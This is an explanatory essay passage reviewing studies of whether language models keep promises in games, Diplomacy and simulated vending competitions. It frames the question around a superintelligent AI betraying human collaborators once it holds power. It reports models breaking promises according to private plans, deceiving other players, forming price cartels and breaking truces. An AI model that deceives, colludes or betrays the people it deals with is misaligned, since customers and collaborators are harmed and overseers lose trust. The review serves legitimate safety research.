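Finally, today's AIs learn from human writing and could pick up something like a human sense of obligation from it. They could equally learn how people make excuses for betrayal. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals because of how developers have trained them, but expect this habit to fail in a superintelligence.

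### Do language models keep their promises?

Existing models often break promises in games when doing so improves their score. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-round games. They told each model what it had publicly promised and what the other players had promised, then let it choose its move in private. On average the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, a small Chinese model, to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

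In one of the games, three players have 5 tokens each and can put any number into a shared pool, which grows by half before they split it equally. If all three contribute everything, each ends up with 7.5. If one player promises 5 but contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each. GPT-5 and three other models broke their promises in about five-sixths of these scenarios, while Qwen3-30B never broke one. Five-sixths is the rate we would expect from a player who broke every promise except a promise to contribute nothing.

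Across all six games, the models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, but only 38.4% of the time when they could gain at the group's expense. The design probably encouraged cheating, though, because the researchers assigned the promises and told the models to maximise their own payout.

A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let models make their own promises. Groups of five played for ten rounds, and in each round every model wrote a private plan, announced a move and then made its real one. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in one game and broke 61.9% in another. In the games with the most broken promises, over 90% of the breaches matched the model's private plan. Some breaches were harmless. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick usually announced an expensive meal and then ordered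 a cheap one.

Models sometimes kept more of their promises when the game was repeated. In the restaurant game, groups of Claude models broke every promise in the first round but only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its promises in all ten rounds. If Claude improved because it expected to meet the same players again, its improvement should not reassure a collaborator much, since an AI that had won would not need to deal with its helpers again.

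A player that trusted the others could do badly. In the restaurant game, a single Llama model among four Claude models earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude models earned 2.62 each. The Llama model seems to have acted on the Claude models' announcements, which they did not treat as binding. Shi and colleagues warn against using their deception rates as estimates for conditions they did not test.

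In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances and then try to capture one another's territory. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) followed four models through eight games each and used GPT-4o to identify promises and check them against the next set of moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. Promises to support another player or join an attack failed most often, about 60% to 78% of the time. Some of these failures may have been mistakes, because the models often gave orders the rules did not allow.

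As they gained territory, almost all the models that Duffy and colleagues studied also came to see the other players as enemies. This looks a lot like a victor turning on its allies, but the rules of Diplomacy encourage it, since a player can win only by taking territory from others. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that over 98% of models' negotiating messages in Diplomacy matched their stated objectives. This is less reassuring than it seems, because a message can match a player's objectives and still contain a promise that the player will break.

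The safety testing company Andon Labs uses a longer test, in which models run competing vending businesses for a simulated year and can email one another. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic) reports that Claude Opus 5, which finished with the most money on average, broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. At least some of these agreements were meant to fix prices, so keeping them would have hurt customers.

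A few months earlier, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had reported that Claude Opus 4.8 formed price cartels less often than earlier Claude models, though it made less money. Opus 5's conduct suggests that one model's good record is weak evidence of how the next model will behave.

The rates in these experiments could easily be higher or lower than the rates for real offers of collaboration. The models were mostly playing against other AIs for points, and may have treated bluffing as part of the game, as people do in poker. They might take more care with a promise to a person who had risked prison or death to help them. But none of these tests gave a model power it could keep permanently, so even a model that kept every promise would have done so while its developers could still retrain it or shut it down.
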